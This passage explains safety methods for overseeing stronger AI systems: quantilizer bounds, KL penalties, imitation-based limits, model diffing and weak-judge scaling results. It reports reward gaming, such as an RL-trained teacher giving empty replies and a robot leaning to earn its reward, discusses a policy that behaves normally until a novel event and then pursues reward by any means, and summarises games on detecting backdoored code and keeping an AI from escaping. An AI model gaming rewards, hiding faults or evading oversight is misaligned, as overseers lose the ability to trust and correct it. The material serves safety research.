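Let *D(a)* be the probability of action *a* under the trusted policy and *Q(a)* its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions had a total probability of *q* and now have a total of 1, so each becomes 1/*q* times as likely. The others drop to 0. (If an action falls on the boundary, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability.) For every action, then,

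*Q(a)* ≤ *D(a)* / *q*.

Now let *h(a)* ≥ 0 be the harm that an action causes. Multiplying both sides by *h(a)* and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q(a)h(a)* ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ *D(a)h(a)*,

so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the trusted policy's. If the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million actions and *q* is 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000. That worst case occurs when every disastrous action is in the top 1 per cent. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might cause a disaster every time.

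The derivation places no conditions on the score, so the bound holds even if the strong model ranks the actions badly or dishonestly. Engineers need to know only how often the trusted policy causes harm. The bound doesn't show which actions the quantilizer will take, or whether they are any good.

The same inequality also limits the benefits. If the trusted policy would write a correct proof of a hard theorem once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10 billion. A quantilizer can therefore draw on a weak model's better ideas but helps little with answers the model would almost never produce, whereas a proof checker can verify a correct proof however unlikely the weak model was to write it.

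### When the quantilizer's bound fails

Harm and benefit have to be counted separately. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000. The policy looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the costly half. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, gives a bound that covers this case. If the trusted policy's hidden effects are no worse than −*k* on average, and no single action has a hidden benefit above *c*, the quantilizer's average hidden effect is at least

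−*k*/*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

In the example, *k* is 0 and *c* is 1,000, so the result is −1,000, which is what the quantilizer gets. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, there is no guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks that reward the wrong thing. In one, a robot that was supposed to hop forward earned its reward by leaning forward. In all three tasks, ordinary reward maximisers scored well on the stated reward but badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of the human demonstrations only on the hopping task, with *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gives a guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the system in the theorem.

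The bound also weakens over a sequence of decisions, because the factor 1/*q* can apply again at each step if harm comes only from a combination of actions. For an aircraft encounter with 60 decisions and *q* = 0.01, the bound on the probability of a harmful sequence would grow by a factor of up to 100^60, which makes it useless. To keep the overall factor at 100, each step could raise probabilities by a factor of only 100^(1/60), or about 1.08. The quantilizer would then discard only the worst 7 per cent of actions at each step, so it would behave much like the trusted policy. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, the model behind the aircraft tables, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the policy in problems small enough to write down in full. Training a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a discussion in Forethought's newsletter.

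### A penalty for diverging from the trusted policy

Developers of language models more often use a penalty. In *reinforcement learning*, an algorithm adjusts a model so that its outputs earn a higher reward, for instance from a reward model. To keep the new policy π close to a reference policy π₀, the algorithm maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the divergence that researchers use to compare students with teachers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that solves this problem. It gives each output *y* with reward *R(y)* a probability proportional to

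π₀(*y*) · e^(*R(y)*/β).

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets KL-penalized training as updating a belief, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence. A strong enough reward can make an option probable even if it was unlikely under the reference policy, and the reward can be wrong.

Suppose a disastrous output has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, and a faulty reward scores it 1 point above everything else. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the output's relative weight by e^10, or about 22,000, and its probability becomes 2.2 per cent. With β = 0.05, the factor is e^20 and the probability is 99.8 per cent. Doubling the reward error with β at 0.1 has the same effect. A quantilizer's factor of 1/*q* doesn't depend on the reward.

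Setting a fixed limit on the divergence avoids this dependence, but a limit that allows a quantilizer can also allow far more dangerous policies with the same divergence. A quantilizer's divergence from its trusted policy is ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for *q* = 0.01. The table shows three ways of measuring departure from the trusted policy, each with the tightest limit that allows this quantilizer.

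| Limit on | Value for *q* = 0.01 | Highest probability it allows for a one-in-a-million action |
|---|---|---|
| The largest increase in any action's probability | 100 times | 0.01% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

The KL divergence is an average, so a policy can concentrate all the divergence a limit allows in one bad action and behave normally otherwise. Its one advantage over total variation distance is that a finite limit completely rules out any action the trusted policy never takes, because a policy that might take such an action has infinite divergence.

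### When the reference is only a copy of the trusted policy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that this advantage disappears if the reference is a model trained to imitate people. Suppose a person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because the training data doesn't rule it out. The divergence of the person from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the training has succeeded. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

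The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is another that behaves identically until some event *E* and then pursues reward by any means. Until *E* happens, both fit the data equally well. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second program has at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.

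A reward-seeking policy can therefore switch to the extreme behaviour once *E* occurs, which adds a one-off divergence of about Δ bits. For Δ = 30 this is about 21 nats, however long the policy runs afterwards. More training data doesn't change the divergence for a given *E*. It only means that the policy must use an event that hasn't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly.

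They then looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy of the model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A small separate model scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. The policy could diverge from the original Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

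With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Starting the run of empty replies used most of the allowance, and continuing it used little. The policy even removed blank lines to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, the teacher could not sustain this as reliably, but it still moved toward empty replies.

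When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the original model's teacher to the 10-nat version in 84.7 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat version in 88.7 per cent. Making the conversations longer under the same total divergence limit did not reduce the share of empty replies, and at 20 nats it increased the share. The longer conversations had lower divergence per token, so a low per-token average does not show that a model is safe.

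A limit of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence, so they infer that the policy stayed close to the imitator while moving further from real people. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how real teachers behave. The experiment used a crude reward, and the behaviour it produced was harmless. It supports the idea that a policy can exploit simple behaviours that an imitator has not ruled out while diverging little from that imitator, but it doesn't show that a language model would wait for a new event and then do something catastrophic.

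Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person's behaviour gives it. Suppose the only two plausible explanations give three actions probabilities of 70, 30 and 0 per cent, and 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The pessimistic imitator uses 60, 20 and 0, and asks a person for help in the remaining 20 per cent of cases. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the person. Nobody knows how to build such an imitator efficiently for language models. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may prevent a system from performing as well as possible.

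### Comparing a new model with an older one

A developer can also use an older, better-understood model to see what has changed in a new one. Total scores are a poor guide to these changes because gains can hide losses, as the flips in compressed models showed. Listing the answers that went from right to wrong gives people specific questions to examine, but the developer needs to know the correct answers.

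When developers have no correct answers to check against, they can look for differences between two models' behaviour and then decide which ones matter, a method called *model diffing*. Most of the flagged differences may be false alarms. Suppose a developer compares two models on 10,000 kinds of request, and the models behave differently on only 10. A test that detects 90 per cent of real differences, but also flags 5 per cent of the other kinds by chance, will flag about 9 real differences and 500 false ones. Repeating the test on the flagged kinds with fresh prompts would leave about 8 real differences and 25 false ones. The Philips engineers likewise replayed each counterexample on the real programs before deciding that either was at fault.

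Researchers can also compare what happens inside the models. If the new model is a further-trained copy of the old one, its units correspond to the old model's units, so a program can subtract one model's internal values from the other's. If the models were trained separately, their units don't correspond, so researchers have to find a common set of patterns that describes both models' values, then look for patterns that only one model uses. Such a pattern may reflect a new ability or just the way the researchers fitted the set, so they still have to show that it affects the model's behaviour.

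### Judges that are weaker than the models they judge

For questions with no formal proof, a weak model can act as a judge. Unlike Lean, a judge can be persuaded by a bad argument, so its reliability may depend on how capable the system it is judging is. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between a weaker *guard* and a stronger opponent.

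They rated the models in each game with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the guard has rating *G* and its opponent *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

A player has a 50 per cent chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, and a 9 per cent chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. For each game, they estimated how many points a model's game rating rises with each point of general ability.

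In the debate game, two copies of a debater argue opposite answers to a question for three rounds. The judge reads the debate and picks a side, but can't see any source text behind the question. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while the debaters' general ability made almost no difference. One likely reason is that both sides improve together, so a stronger argument for the wrong answer meets a stronger rebuttal. Two other sets of questions gave similar results. On a fourth, BoolQ, performance mostly stayed flat as judges or debaters became more capable.

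Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the weaker side has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one secret opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

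A judge who picked at random would be right half the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Debate therefore looks much the safest, even though at this gap it has given the judge very little information about which answer is right. The encouraging result is that more persuasive debaters didn't make judges less accurate.

In the code game, the guard inspects a program that passes all its ordinary tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. More capable opponents won more often, but mainly because more of their faulty programs worked as intended. Among those that did, the faults from more capable models were no harder to detect. The programs were short, and many of the faults would have been obvious to a person, so the result may not hold for large software projects.

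*Nested oversight* splits a large gap in ability into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether a chain helps depends on how easy the job is for the guard, the model doing the checking, when both sides are equally capable. The table applies the formulas of Engels and colleagues to two cases in which a guard would beat the strongest model directly only 15 per cent of the time. Both cases assume that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight game, for both sides.

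| Lead in general ability | Guard's success against an equal opponent | Best chain | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 points | 76% | 2 steps | 18% |
| 1,000 points | 98% | 6 steps | 76% |

In the second case, each step is only 167 points, and the guard wins about 96 per cent of the time at each step. In the first case, the guard loses so often even against equals that extra steps add almost as much risk as they remove. The calculation treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes its check can be trusted to guard the next step. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and note that errors in a real chain could compound.
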